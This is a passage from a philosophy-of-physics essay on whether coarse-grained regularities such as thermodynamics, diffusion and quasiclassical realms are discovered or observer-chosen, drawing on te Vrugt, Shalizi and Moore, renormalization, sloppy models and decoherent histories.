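Te Vrugt shows that forwards compatibility needs both of Zwanzig's assumptions, so a suitable starting density is not enough if memory persists, as it does in glass. When a dense liquid cools into a glass, each particle gets trapped among its neighbours. Some of the discarded variables then change as slowly as the ones physicists keep, and a standard theory of glasses predicts that the material may never reach equilibrium. Physicists derive this theory with the same coarse-graining method they use for ordinary liquids, so whether a system reaches equilibrium depends on the material and not on coarse-graining alone.

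Te Vrugt also thinks Robertson is too pessimistic in denying that there is any general guide to choosing P. Physicists usually keep the variables that change slowly. These include conserved quantities such as energy and momentum and, in a crystal, certain gentle distortions of the lattice. The amount of a conserved quantity in a large region can change only by flow across the region's boundary, which takes time. This is good evidence that high-level regularities are discovered, because which quantities are conserved does not depend on the observer.

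Human limits do explain some coarse-graining. Engineers who simulate turbulent air around a wind turbine calculate the large eddies and use an approximate model for the small ones. They need the model because the large eddies are not autonomous; their motion depends on the small ones. The engineers would calculate the small eddies too if their computers were fast enough.

A subtler human element may remain even in the successful cases. The usual form of ρ_r follows a principle from Jaynes and adds as little information as possible to the average values of the chosen variables. Te Vrugt therefore regards the exact density as a fact about the system, and the relevant density as an expression of what we know about it. But whether the chosen averages have an equation of their own is still a physical fact.

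### The direction of time

Zwanzig's method also works in reverse, so it does not explain why entropy rises towards the future. If we evolve the density backwards for a moment, blur it, and repeat, the coarse-grained entropy rises towards the past. For a half-melted ice cube, this would imply that the cube had been more melted an hour earlier. Physicists discard the backward version because it gives false results, and Robertson acknowledges that they put the direction in "by hand".

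The time at which the irrelevant part is assumed to be zero matters. If physicists assume this at the start of each experiment, the argument seems to justify the false conclusions about what happened earlier. Wallace therefore makes the assumption once, at the beginning of the universe, much as Albert and Loewer assume a low-entropy beginning. Te Vrugt defends making it at the start of each experiment for everyday laboratory work. Outside forces usually hold the system in place before an experiment, so there is no reason to apply the laws for an undisturbed system to that earlier period. But the system had to settle down under those forces, which is already a one-way process, so this defence cannot explain the direction of time in general.

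Coarse-graining thus explains the form of the one-way equations but not their direction. This doesn't make the direction subjective, although Carlo Rovelli has suggested that even the low entropy of the early universe is relative to the variables through which we interact with it.

### Causal states

Autonomy cannot be the only standard for a good coarse-graining. Treating all of phase space as one cell gives a perfectly autonomous description, since the probability of the system being in that cell is always 1, but the description contains no information. To exclude it, we have to say what a description should be able to predict.

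Shalizi and Moore let the observer decide this. An observer starts with some variables that they can measure and care about. If the past values of these variables help to predict the future once the present values are known, something is missing, and the observer has to add to the description. Shalizi and Moore group the possible histories of the measurements into causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if and only if they give the same probabilities for everything that might follow:

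P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2).

Suppose a counter moves around a clock face, one place per second. Nine times out of ten it keeps going in the same direction, and otherwise it turns back. An observer records only its position. If the counter is at 3, its position alone leaves 2 and 4 equally likely to come next. But the history "2, 3" gives a 90% chance of 4, while "4, 3" gives a 10% chance, so these histories belong to different causal states. The histories "1, 2, 3" and "3, 2, 3" belong to the same one, because the counter reached 3 moving clockwise both times and nothing earlier affects what comes next. There are 24 causal states, one for each combination of position and direction.

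These causal states predict their own future, and they are the coarsest states that predict the positions as well as the whole history does. Any other grouping that predicts as well must separate histories with different futures, so it can only divide the causal states further. The observer chose to record positions, but the counter's rule of motion made it necessary to add direction.

An observer who records only whether the counter's position is odd or even finds just two causal states, because the position alternates between odd and even whichever way the counter moves.

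Physicists make similar adjustments to real variables. How a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field depends on which fields it was exposed to before, but physicists no longer need that history once they include the iron's present magnetization as a variable. Sometimes they remove a variable instead. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals behave the same either way up, so recording which end is on top adds nothing to the predictions.

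Shalizi and Moore also propose measuring how good a set of variables is by the proportion of the information in their present state that bears on their future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87%) help to predict its value a millisecond later. Specifying all the molecules takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits, and half of these bear on the state a nanosecond later. Shalizi and Moore say that high-level variables emerge from low-level ones when they are a coarse-graining that can be predicted more efficiently.

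This comparison requires no human senses, but it is a poor way to choose between descriptions. The counter's position and direction together take 4.58 bits, of which about 4.12, or 90%, help predict the next second. The odd-or-even description takes one bit, which perfectly predicts whether the next position will be odd or even. The measure therefore favours the odd-or-even description, which is almost useless for finding the counter.

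Physicists who start from the density at each point of a fluid arrive at the equations for flow, and those who start from totals for the whole fluid arrive at thermodynamics. Shalizi and Moore argue that neither description is more objective, because the two answer different questions. They conclude that every question has a definite answer but that Nature "has no preferred questions". This is the selection answer, with a precise account of what the observer and the world each contribute.

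They may go too far in saying that no questions are preferred. By their own account, nobody knows why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, including systems with radically different microscopic physics. If no questions were preferred, temperature's wide usefulness would be a strange coincidence. Te Vrugt's point about slow variables may partly explain it, since energy is conserved in all these systems.

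### Relative to resources

Maxwell's version of the charge was that heat is confused molecular motion, work is orderly motion, and confusion exists only in relation to a mind. In *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, Robertson and Prunkl (2023) reply that quantum mechanics allows the distinction without any mention of order. Work is the part of a change in a system's energy that comes from changes in external conditions, such as the movement of a piston, and heat is the part that comes from the system's interaction with its surroundings. The derivation uses average values, so it relies on quantum probabilities, which most physicists regard as the most objective probabilities in nature. It also takes the division between the system and its surroundings as given.

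Maxwell's other argument used an imaginary demon, a tiny being that could lower the entropy of a gas by handling its molecules one at a time. He thought only clumsiness prevented people from doing the same. People can now manipulate single molecules, but this has not raised the maximum efficiency of engines. One proposed reason is Landauer's principle, according to which erasing one bit of the demon's memory raises the entropy elsewhere by at least k ln 2. Philosophers and physicists still dispute its proofs. Robertson and Prunkl add that if anyone thought the second law could be beaten in a useful way, there would be much research on it. That is sensible evidence about engines, but it doesn't show what a demon-sized creature would regard as a regularity.

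Some accounts treat entropy as relative to available resources rather than subjective. On this view, a thermodynamic theory starts from a fixed list of operations, and entropy limits how much work those operations can extract. Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of ΘΔᶜˢ*, defines entropy in this way. For each operation on the list that leads from state a to state b, one divides the heat the system absorbs from each source by that source's temperature and adds the results. The entropy difference between a and b is the smallest number that none of these totals exceeds.

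This definition accounts for the two kinds of argon without reference to anyone's knowledge, because each list has its own correct entropy difference. If the list contains only the removal of the partition, the gas absorbs no heat as it mixes, and the entropy difference is zero. If the list also contains the two pistons, the gas can absorb up to 1,730 joules at 300 kelvin, and the difference is 5.76 joules per kelvin.

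The operations also don't have to be ones that people can perform. Climate scientists vary volcanic output in their models to find out how much of the recent warming is due to volcanoes, although nobody can control a volcano. Myrvold thinks people call entropy subjective because they assume that anything not contained in a system's physical state must be in somebody's mind, but a relation between a system and a list of operations is in neither.

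Robertson and Prunkl compare this with special relativity. The time between two events depends on the frame of reference, but all observers agree on what it is in any given frame, and nobody concludes that time is a matter of opinion. Likewise, an experimenter without the pistons can agree with Jaynes's chemist about how much work the pistons would yield. The comparison is less helpful on whether one list of operations is privileged. Relativity also provides a quantity that is the same in every frame, the spacetime interval between events. Entropy has no obvious counterpart, and nothing in physics marks out one list of operations as correct.

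The charge is therefore right about choice. Jaynes was correct that the positions and velocities of the molecules do not by themselves fix the entropy, which also depends on a chosen list of operations, and people usually choose a list that matches what they can do. Robertson accepts something similar about high-level regularities in general. The second law might not be an obvious regularity to a being the size of Maxwell's demon, and the centre of mass of a city's population may follow a rule that humans cannot spot. But Redhead's complaint that the rise in entropy comes from the blurring is mistaken wherever the density is forwards-compatible. In those cases the exact motion of the molecules already contains the rise, and a being that could follow every molecule would find it by averaging once.

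## Why large-scale behaviour ignores most small-scale detail

Neither Fodor nor Robertson had much of an explanation for why large-scale behaviour so often depends on so little small-scale detail, but for some systems a short calculation shows why.

### Fast and slow differences

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied nearly decomposable systems, in which groups of variables are only weakly linked, like the parts of Simon's hierarchies. Their example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles.

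Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Heat passes between cubicles in the same room at rate 1, and between any two cubicles in different rooms at rate 0.01. The temperature of the first cubicle in room A then obeys

dT_A1/dt = (T_A2 − T_A1) + 0.01(T_B1 − T_A1) + 0.01(T_B2 − T_A1).

The difference between the two cubicles decays at a rate of 2.02, as we find by subtracting the second cubicle's equation from the first's. The difference between the room averages decays at a rate of only 0.04, as we find by averaging the equations over each room and then subtracting.

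If the cubicles in room A start at 30°C and 10°C, and those in room B at 14°C and 6°C, the rooms average 20°C and 10°C. After three units of time, the cubicles in room A differ by only 0.05 degrees, but the room averages still differ by 8.9 degrees. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict all four temperatures.

An observer could instead average the temperatures of the first cubicles in the two rooms, and separately those of the second cubicles. The current values of these two averages are also enough to predict their later values, but the difference between them shrinks at the fast rate of 2.02. After three units of time they differ by 0.03 degrees, and an observer can't tell from them that one room is much warmer than the other. Only the room averages stay informative for long, because of where the walls are.

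The room averages in this building are autonomous from the start because every cubicle has the same links to the other room. Suppose instead that heat can cross only between the second cubicle of room A, at 10°C, and the first cubicle of room B, at 14°C, at rate 0.04. Room A is warmer on average, but heat at first flows into it, so a forecast based only on the averages gets the direction wrong. Once temperatures have evened out within each room, the flow reverses and the difference between the rooms decays at a rate of 0.0392. A forecast based only on the averages would put the rate at 0.04, about 2% too high. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how such errors depend on the strength of the links between groups.

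The method fails when those links are strong. If the rate between cubicles in different rooms is 0.5 instead of 0.01, differences within a room decay at a rate of 3 and differences between rooms at a rate of 2. In the original building, 91% of the difference between rooms remains when differences within a room have fallen to 1% of their original size. With the stronger links, only about 5% remains, which leaves very little for the room temperatures to predict.

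Very few of all conceivable patterns of interaction are nearly decomposable. Real systems often are, and one physical reason is that strong forces tend to bind parts into units that interact only weakly with each other. Positive and negative charges attract each other and form neutral atoms, so gravity controls the motion of the planets even though it is by far the weaker force. Similarly, the atoms in a water molecule have already formed their strong bonds, so the bonds between neighbouring molecules are at most about a tenth as strong. These facts do not depend on what people can understand, so they partly answer Simon's worry that we merely fail to notice or understand systems without a hierarchy.

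### Removing every second spin

Some systems have no gap between fast and slow processes or between small and large ones. A fluid at its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, has fluctuations of every size. Physicists study such systems with the renormalization group, a method that Kenneth Wilson and others developed in the 1960s and 1970s. They use it to calculate how the parameters of a description change as they remove small-scale detail.

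The Ising chain is a simple example. It is a row of atomic magnets, or spins, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1). The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp[K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + …)], where K measures how strongly neighbours tend to align and gets smaller as the temperature rises. To remove the second spin, add up the contributions from its two possible values:

e^{K(s₁ + s₃)} + e^{−K(s₁ + s₃)}.

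The sum is 2 cosh 2K if the first and third spins agree, and 2 if they differ. The first and third spins therefore behave like neighbours with a new coupling K′. For neighbours with coupling K′, agreement is e^{2K′} times as probable as disagreement, so e^{2K′} = cosh 2K. A standard identity turns this into

tanh K′ = tanh² K.

If K = 1, removing every second spin gives K′ ≈ 0.66. Repeating the step gives 0.35, 0.11, 0.013 and 0.00016. By then, the remaining spins are 32 places apart in the original chain and almost independent. A chain that starts with K = 2 takes more steps, but its K also approaches zero. Keeping every third spin instead gives tanh K′ = tanh³ K, so K′ again shrinks towards zero as the step is repeated.

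This calculation is exact. The new chain gives the remaining spins the same probabilities as the old one did, so a mind with unlimited memory would get the same result.

K = 0 is a fixed point, so removing spins leaves it unchanged. The chain's only other fixed point is infinite K, where all the spins align. In two or three dimensions there is another fixed point in between, and it governs the critical temperature, at which the magnet looks statistically the same at every scale. Removing spins in two or three dimensions also creates new couplings between more distant spins, so physicists have to track many parameters.

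Near a fixed point, certain combinations of parameters are multiplied by b^y when the scale becomes b times coarser. A combination is called relevant if y is positive and irrelevant if y is negative. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) gives the values for the two-dimensional Ising model. The distance from the critical temperature has y = 1 and the external magnetic field has y = 15/8, while two of the irrelevant combinations have y = −2 and y = −4. At a scale ten times coarser, the first two are 10 and about 75 times larger, and the other two are 100 and 10,000 times smaller. Magnets that differ only in irrelevant combinations therefore look increasingly alike at coarser scales.

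### Fluids and magnets

This explains a surprising agreement between measurements on very different materials. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour is proportional to (T_c − T)^β. For sulphur hexafluoride, the exponent β is about 0.33. An exponent of about 0.33 also describes how magnetic order fades with rising temperature in manganese fluoride, a crystal in which neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. The three-dimensional Ising model gives 0.326, while an older theory, which replaces each molecule's surroundings with an average, gives 0.5. Measurements can easily distinguish the two predictions. If the temperature comes a hundred times closer to T_c, the density difference shrinks by a factor of 4.5 according to the Ising model, but by a factor of ten according to the older theory.

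A fluid resembles a magnet if we divide it into small cells and label each cell +1 if it is denser than average and −1 if it is less dense. Molecules attract, so neighbouring cells tend to have the same sign. Everything else that distinguishes the fluid from the Ising model is irrelevant in the technical sense, so the fluid and the magnet belong to the same universality class. The number of dimensions and the symmetry of the spins largely determine the class. Magnets whose spins can point in any direction, for example, belong to another class, with β of about 0.37.

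Adding the shape of the molecules to the Ising model would not improve its value for β, so the model is not a rough tool of the kind Rosenberg saw in biology. *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) makes the general point that a minimal model in the right universality class gives quantitatively accurate predictions, however unrealistic it looks. Physicists have used such models to study the onset of turbulence in certain flows.

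*Why is there Universal Macro Behavior* recounts that the philosopher of physics Robert Batterman offered the renormalization group as an answer to Fodor's puzzle. The method separates the microscopic details that affect large-scale behaviour from those that don't, and so explains how different materials can behave alike. It is a good answer for fluids and magnets, but limited even there, because Rizi notes that this kind of universality appears only close to a continuous phase transition. The critical temperature also depends on the material, and is about 319 kelvin for sulphur hexafluoride and 67 kelvin for manganese fluoride.

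### Parameters that lose their influence

*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing a system's states from compressing its parameters. Replacing four cubicle temperatures with two room temperatures compresses the states. The parameters are the fixed numbers in the system's laws, such as the rates at which heat passes through the walls. They are compressed if the large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of them.

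Machta and colleagues measured this with the Fisher information matrix. If a model with parameters θ gives an observation x the probability P_θ(x), the entries of the matrix are

g_μν = −Σₓ P_θ(x) ∂² log P_θ(x) / ∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν.

The matrix measures how easily observations can distinguish two models with slightly different parameters. Each of its eigenvectors is a combination of parameters, and the eigenvalue measures how strongly that combination affects the observations. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called "stiff", and those with small ones "sloppy". If one combination's eigenvalue is 10^10 times smaller than another's, measuring it to the same precision takes 10^10 times as much data.

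The first model that Machta and colleagues studied consists of particles that start at one point on a line. At each step, a particle stays where it is or jumps up to three places in either direction, so there are seven jump rates. After one step, the number of particles at each place reveals each rate separately, and all seven eigenvalues equal 1. After many steps t, the eigenvalues grow or shrink in proportion to the following powers of t:

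| What the combination affects | Eigenvalue | If t is 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of particles | t^{3/2} | 1,000 times larger |
| Average drift | t^{1/2} | 10 times larger |
| Rate of spreading | t^{−1/2} | 10 times smaller |
| Lopsidedness of the distribution | t^{−3/2} | 1,000 times smaller |

The remaining three shrink even faster. The standard diffusion equation contains only the first three quantities, which is why it works for so many substances.

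Two sets of rates show how detail is lost. In the first, each of the seven jumps has a probability of 1/7. In the second, jumps of exactly two places have a probability of 25% in each direction, and the other five jumps have 10% each. Both sets give the same rate of spreading. They are easy to tell apart after one step, when 14% of the particles are two places to the right with the first set and 25% with the second. After 100 steps, both produce a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 places, and the heights of the two peaks differ by only about 0.03%.

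The second model was a two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, with 64 × 64 spins and 13 parameters. When all the spins were visible, two combinations of parameters stood out and the other eleven had roughly similar influence. Machta and colleagues then repeatedly hid half of the visible spins. The two prominent combinations, which correspond to the temperature and the magnetic field, kept nearly all their influence. The eigenvalues of the others fell by factors of about 2, 8 or 32 at each step. At those rates, six steps would make them about 64, 260,000 or a billion times smaller.

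In the diffusion model, no combination of jump rates mattered more than any other until the observations became coarse. Distance can make such detail unimportant to things other than human observers. A bacterium that feeds on molecules diffusing from a far-off source receives them after a great many steps, so its food supply depends on the drift and the rate of spreading and hardly at all on the individual jump rates, whether or not anyone has ever studied diffusion. This is a problem for a defender of the limits answer, who could otherwise take the model to show that the detail seems unimportant only because people look from too far away.

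### Whether most systems are like this

*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) proposes that simple theories succeed in a complicated world because of parameter compression. Freeborn (2023), in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, describes an example from biology. A model of how cells respond to a growth factor has 15 independent equations and 48 parameters. Researchers removed the sloppiest parameter combinations one at a time, leaving 6 equations and 12 parameters that still serve the model's original purpose. In one place, a single parameter replaced the eight needed for a chain of four reactions.

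Freeborn thinks this only partly explains the success of science. One difficulty is that sloppiness can come from how people write a model. If you fit a curve with the powers x, x², x³ and so on, the parameters are sloppy, because between 0 and 1 these powers have similar shapes and can stand in for one another. Rewriting the same curve with Legendre polynomials, which don't overlap like this, can remove the sloppiness without changing any prediction. Researchers have responded with a definition that doesn't depend on how the model is written. It measures how far the predictions can move when each combination of parameters varies over its full range. But the unit of distance is the uncertainty of the data, so the result still depends partly on what people can measure.

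A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes many real systems are sloppy. Models are provably sloppy if their predictions vary smoothly enough with conditions such as time, but Freeborn points out that nobody knows how often real systems meet this requirement.

The existing evidence comes from models that scientists managed to build and fit to data, so it has the same weakness as Simon's judgement that non-hierarchic systems are rare. Machta and colleagues cite seventeen such models from systems biology, all of them sloppy. Evidence from the renormalization group has the same weakness, since physicists may prefer to study systems where the method works. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) notes that the method requires the simplified model to have the same form as the original, as the Ising chain does after every second spin is removed. According to *Renormalization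 for Philosophers* (2014), no single version of the method works for all possible theories, although the different versions don't contradict one another.

The philosopher Laura Ruetsche, whom Freeborn discusses, objects that such results cover only the theories someone has thought to include. In the nineteenth century, physicists could have added small corrections to Newton's law of gravity to fit new astronomical data, and shown that all the corrected theories agree with Newton's at large scales. General relativity would not have been among them. This is a good reason not to treat the results as proof that current theories will survive. It is a weaker objection to the regularities themselves, since Newton's law still predicts the paths of most planets very accurately.

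### What autonomy requires

The philosopher of science James Woodward comments on Batterman's work in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023). He defines autonomy in terms of interventions, whereas Robertson defined it with probabilities. Under Woodward's definition, if we hold the high-level variables fixed and change the low-level ones in any way consistent with those fixed values, the outcome should stay the same.

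A theory can be autonomous for one purpose and not for another. The Navier–Stokes equations have the same form for water and oil, but they need one number for each liquid, its viscosity, which depends on its molecules. The classical theory of thin gases explains a great deal, but it gives the wrong values for the heat needed to warm some of them, which physicists need quantum mechanics to correct. A theory may also need information from a higher level. A theory of cancer that mentions only genes is incomplete, because the stiffness of the surrounding tissue affects how tumours grow.

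Woodward argues that multiple realization, on which Fodor relied, is not enough for autonomy. Our everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires might hold for human brains only when the wiring and chemistry are exactly right, and for silicon Martian brains only in some equally special condition. They would then have two different physical bases, but the slightest disturbance to either would upset them. To be autonomous, they have to survive the changes that normally happen inside each brain. They seem to do so in human brains, since neurons fire unpredictably and die, and people go on thinking much as before.

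Woodward also compares Batterman's approach with Loewer's. A universe that began with high entropy might contain no fluids, but this doesn't explain why fluids obey the Navier–Stokes equations rather than others. Loewer's proposal also leaves open how sensitive the large-scale laws are to the exact starting state. For Woodward, autonomy requires that most microscopic starting states of the right general kind lead to similar large-scale behaviour.

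Averaging over the smallest parts does not always yield autonomous variables. Batterman's *A Middle Way* emphasises structures of intermediate size, such as the grains and layers in a solid. For example, a block might be made of equal amounts of two materials in alternating layers, one with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and the other with a stiffness of 2. If you pull along the layers, both materials have to stretch equally, and the stiffness of the block is the ordinary average, 101. If you pull across them, the soft layers do nearly all the stretching, and the stiffness is 2/(1/200 + 1/2), or about 4. The proportions are the same in both cases, so no average over the atoms alone can give both values. To calculate them, an engineer needs to know how the layers are arranged, but not where every atom is.

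Woodward suspects that something similar is true of economies. Some macroeconomic models go straight from individual choices to the whole economy and leave out banks and housing markets. Before the recession that began in 2007, many people expected house prices in different parts of the United States to move independently. If five regions each have a one in twenty chance of a slump in a given year, and the slumps are independent, all five will slump together about once in three million years. If the slumps have a common cause, such as a shortage of credit, all five could slump together almost as often as once in twenty years.

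### Chaos and the discovery answer

Small-scale detail sometimes determines large-scale behaviour. One example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole-number part each time. An error of one part in a million in the starting number doubles at every step, and after 20 steps it is as large as the whole range. An observer who records only whether the number is above or below one half can predict the next entry no better than a coin toss. That entry depends on a digit the record leaves out, and no choice of walls or distances makes the digit matter less.

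Even here, some high-level regularities survive. For almost every starting number, the sequence spends half its time above one half. The molecules of a gas also move chaotically, but the gas still has a predictable temperature. So chaos rules out some high-level variables but not others, depending on the system.

For the systems in these calculations, there is a strong case that high-level regularities are discovered. The insulation in the walls, the number of dimensions and the number of steps a particle has taken determine which details matter, and none of these is a fact about minds. The calculations also set some high-level variables apart from arbitrary averages, because the influence of these variables lasts while that of others fades. Extending this conclusion to species, prices and beliefs is much more speculative, because biologists and economists can rarely write down the low-level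 laws, let alone calculate which of their details disappear.

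## Whether the same universe allows other large-scale laws

The calculations for rooms, magnets and diffusing particles explain why some high-level variables keep their influence, but they do not rule out that other variables in the same systems follow laws of their own. Quantum mechanics makes this possibility harder to dismiss, because it allows descriptions of the same events that nobody can combine into a single description.

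### Histories and interference

A coarse-grained history is a list of rough facts at chosen times, such as the Moon's position to the nearest kilometre every hour. In classical physics, every such history has a probability, and the probability that either of two histories happens is the sum of their individual probabilities. This addition rule can fail in quantum mechanics.

Suppose an electron can reach a screen through either of two slits. Physicists assign each route an amplitude, a number that can be negative (and is in general complex), then add the amplitudes and square the result. If the amplitudes at some spot are 0.1 and −0.1, either route alone would give a probability of 0.01, but together they give zero. At a spot where both are 0.1, the probability is 0.04 instead of 0.02. In general,

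p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) + 2 Re D(A, B),

where D(A, B) measures the interference between histories A and B. Histories decohere when D is close to zero for every pair, and only then can they have ordinary probabilities.

Contact with the surroundings is one cause of decoherence. If air molecules bounce off the electron differently at each slit, they carry away a trace of its route, and the probability becomes 0.02 at both spots. The physicist Hartle (2008), in *The quasiclassical realms of this quantum universe*, gives the time this takes in a simple model of an object in warm surroundings:

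t ≈ ħ² / (2MγkTΔ²).

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, M is the object's mass, γ is the rate at which friction slows it, T is the temperature and Δ is the distance between two possible positions. For a one-gram weight at room temperature, with friction that would take a year to slow it and positions a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the time is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ seconds, whether or not anyone is looking at it.

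The same contact also jostles the object, so decoherence alone does not make it predictable. The object must also be heavy enough to stay on its path despite the jostling. Hartle concludes that predictable behaviour requires more coarse-graining than decoherence does.

### The everyday realm

In *Equivalent Sets of Histories and Multiple Quasiclassical Realms*, Gell-Mann and Hartle call any decohering set of histories a realm. A realm is quasiclassical if its histories mostly follow approximate deterministic laws and any more detailed set would either not decohere or not mostly follow such laws.

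The everyday quasiclassical realm consists of histories of energy, momentum and particle numbers, averaged over small volumes. These quantities are conserved or nearly so, and therefore change slowly, as te Vrugt also stressed. Each volume soon settles into a local equilibrium, which the averages determine. The conservation laws then become equations for the averages alone, such as the Navier–Stokes equations. The volumes must be large enough for decoherence and predictability but small enough to settle quickly. Hartle takes the smallest volumes that work and says the resulting realms are "a feature of our universe and not a matter of our choice".

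But Hartle also says that quantum mechanics by itself does not single out any realm. He and Gell-Mann use evolution to explain why people rely on this one. They call anything that collects information, makes predictions and acts on them an "information gathering and utilizing system", a term that covers people, bacteria and some computers. Such systems do well if they track variables regular enough to predict. For example, a bird that navigates by the stars has eyes that register where the stars are, not quantum superpositions of different skies. This is the selection answer applied to quantum theory, except that the unused realms may be impossible to combine with the one we use.

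### Incompatible accounts of the same events

A particle in one of three boxes illustrates incompatibility. It starts with an amplitude of 1/√3 for each box, and an experimenter later finds it in a state with amplitudes 1/√3, 1/√3 and −1/√3. Multiplying the earlier and later amplitudes for each box gives 1/3 for the routes through boxes 1 and 2, and −1/3 for the route through box 3.

We can ask whether the particle was in box 1 in the meantime. The alternative, that it was in box 2 or box 3, has an amplitude of 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the two histories do not interfere, and the particle was in box 1 with probability one. The same reasoning puts it in box 2 with probability one. To get a contradiction, we would have to combine the two conclusions, but histories that distinguish all three boxes do interfere and have no ordinary probabilities. Gell-Mann and Hartle therefore recommend using words like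 "happen" and "exist" only within a single realm.

In *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics*, Dowker and Kent (1996) argued that this freedom leaves the theory unable to predict the most basic fact of experience. Consistent histories are those that satisfy this kind of condition on interference. Even in tiny model systems, the collection of consistent sets quickly becomes too complicated to classify. Hartle had written that dinosaurs roamed the earth. On Dowker and Kent's reading, that is true in one consistent set that fits the present evidence, but other sets fit the same evidence and contain events that cannot be combined with dinosaurs. Dowker and Kent compare the result to a library of fables from which one may choose any or none.

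The same difficulty applies to the future. A set of histories that has been quasiclassical until today has many consistent continuations, depending on which questions about tomorrow it contains, and most of them are not quasiclassical. Without a rule for choosing a set, the theory doesn't predict whether ordinary objects such as tables will still exist tomorrow.

Dowker and Kent did not think evolution could supply the rule. A creature in the everyday realm can exploit only quasiclassical variables, so natural selection there cannot explain why the creature experiences that realm and not another. The same creature also appears in many consistent sets. Saying which of them describes its experience would require a theory connecting physics with experience, and nobody has one. This is a good objection to the claim that evolution explains the whole realm, but it does not affect the more modest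 claim that evolution explains which everyday quantities eyes and ears register.

### Attempts to narrow the choice

Wojciech Zurek had also pointed out that consistency permits very unclassical behaviour. He adds predictability as a criterion, ranking the possible states of an object by how much entropy they gain through contact with the surroundings and keeping those that gain least. An object in an equal superposition of two distant places soon becomes, for all practical purposes, an even mixture of the two, which adds one bit of entropy. An object already in one place gains much less over the same time. The criterion thus favours definite positions without reference to anyone's senses. But it requires first dividing the universe into object and surroundings, much as the theorem about natural latents required Alice and Bob to agree on the parts of their world.

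In *Decoherence and Ontology*, Wallace (2011) denies that quantum mechanics needs an additional rule. Following Dennett, he counts a pattern as real if theories that include it explain and predict well. Quasiclassical patterns meet this standard because decoherence allows them to evolve without disturbing one another. Their boundary doesn't have to be exact. Vibrations in a crystal can behave like particles, called phonons, as long as they do not decay too fast. Physicists don't doubt that phonons exist, even though no precise lifetime separates them from mere vibrations.

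That is a reasonable answer to the demand for precision, but it doesn't show that the everyday realm is unique. By Wallace's standard, a different realm with equally good theories would be just as real. He also says no mechanical procedure can determine which high-level patterns to look for in a system. Somebody has to think of a description and then find out whether it works.

Until recently, physicists relied mostly on approximations to argue about which histories decohere. In *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, Strasberg, Reinhard and Schindler (2023) solved the Schrödinger equation exactly for a model of heat exchange and directly calculated the interference between histories covering up to five times. Two alternatives at each of five times give 32 histories, and 240 pairs that could interfere. Strasberg and colleagues also asked how well an experimenter could distinguish the true process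 from one with all interference removed. If the two sets of probabilities differ by 1% on their scale, the best possible guess from a single run is right 50.5% of the time.

For slow, coarse quantities, interference fell exponentially as the number of particles grew. The calculation did not divide the world into object and surroundings or need a special starting state. *Decoherence of Histories* (Wang and Strasberg, 2024) reports that coarse spin quantities in a chain of magnetic atoms decohered much better when the chain's motion was chaotic. These results are good evidence that everyday variables decohere, but they don't rule out that other kinds do too.

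Many other sets of histories probably decohere too. In *Decoherent Histories from Local Spectral Dephasing in Quantum Many-Body Systems*, Gu (2026) proves that histories of a small local property decohere, with high probability, if its value soon stops depending on its past values. The proof assumes random waiting times between observations and a sufficiently mixed starting state. One such property could be the direction of a single spin in a long chain. If up and down are equally likely at each of five observations, each of the 32 possible histories has a probability of about 1/32. The spin's record then obeys the rules of probability, but it is no more predictable than a series of coin tosses. Decoherence therefore admits many sets of histories with no useful laws, and most of the narrowing has to come from also requiring predictability.

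Even the good cases have exceptions. In *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems*, Strasberg, Schindler and colleagues (2026) found that strong interference returns in long histories whose outcomes are statistically very atypical under the standard rule for quantum probabilities.

### Rovelli's special variables

Carlo Rovelli gives the observer's physical makeup a larger role. He proposes that the low entropy of the past may be due to the subsystem we belong to, rather than to the universe having begun in a special state. Our subsystem interacts with everything else through relatively few quantities, and these define the coarse-graining we use to calculate entropy. In a rich enough universe in a typical state, some subsystems will happen to interact through quantities for which entropy is low in one direction of time. Creatures that gather and use information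 would belong to such subsystems, and they would call that direction the past.

Suppose 100 molecules are spread evenly through a box, 50 in each half, and the 50 on the left at noon are painted red. A creature that responds only to red molecules would find them perfectly sorted at noon and mixed soon afterwards, although the arrangement of all 100 was never unusual. But there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 to paint, and only one puts all the red molecules on the left at noon. The improbability is now in the choice of which molecules to paint rather than in their arrangement. Rovelli accepts this kind of exchange, since he holds that the special thing is our coupling to the world.

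Hartle's account suggests an objection to Rovelli's proposal. The everyday variables are local averages of quantities such as energy and momentum, and conservation laws distinguish them from other variables, so they do not look chosen to fit a particular arrangement. Relative to these variables, entropy was low in the early universe because matter and space were almost uniform, and gravity has raised it since by gathering matter into clumps. If our variables were special only because they fitted an otherwise typical state, we would expect them to be complicated and peculiar. A special beginning better explains why entropy relative to such simple variables was low throughout the visible universe. Rovelli's proposal remains possible, but nobody has found a subsystem in our universe whose variables give it a different past.

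### Wolfram's observers

In *Observer Theory*, Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist who created Mathematica, makes the much stronger claim that general relativity, quantum mechanics and the second law of thermodynamics follow from two facts about observers. They can do only a limited amount of computation, and they believe that they persist through time. In his account, they observe the "ruliad", the result of running every possible computational rule in every possible way.

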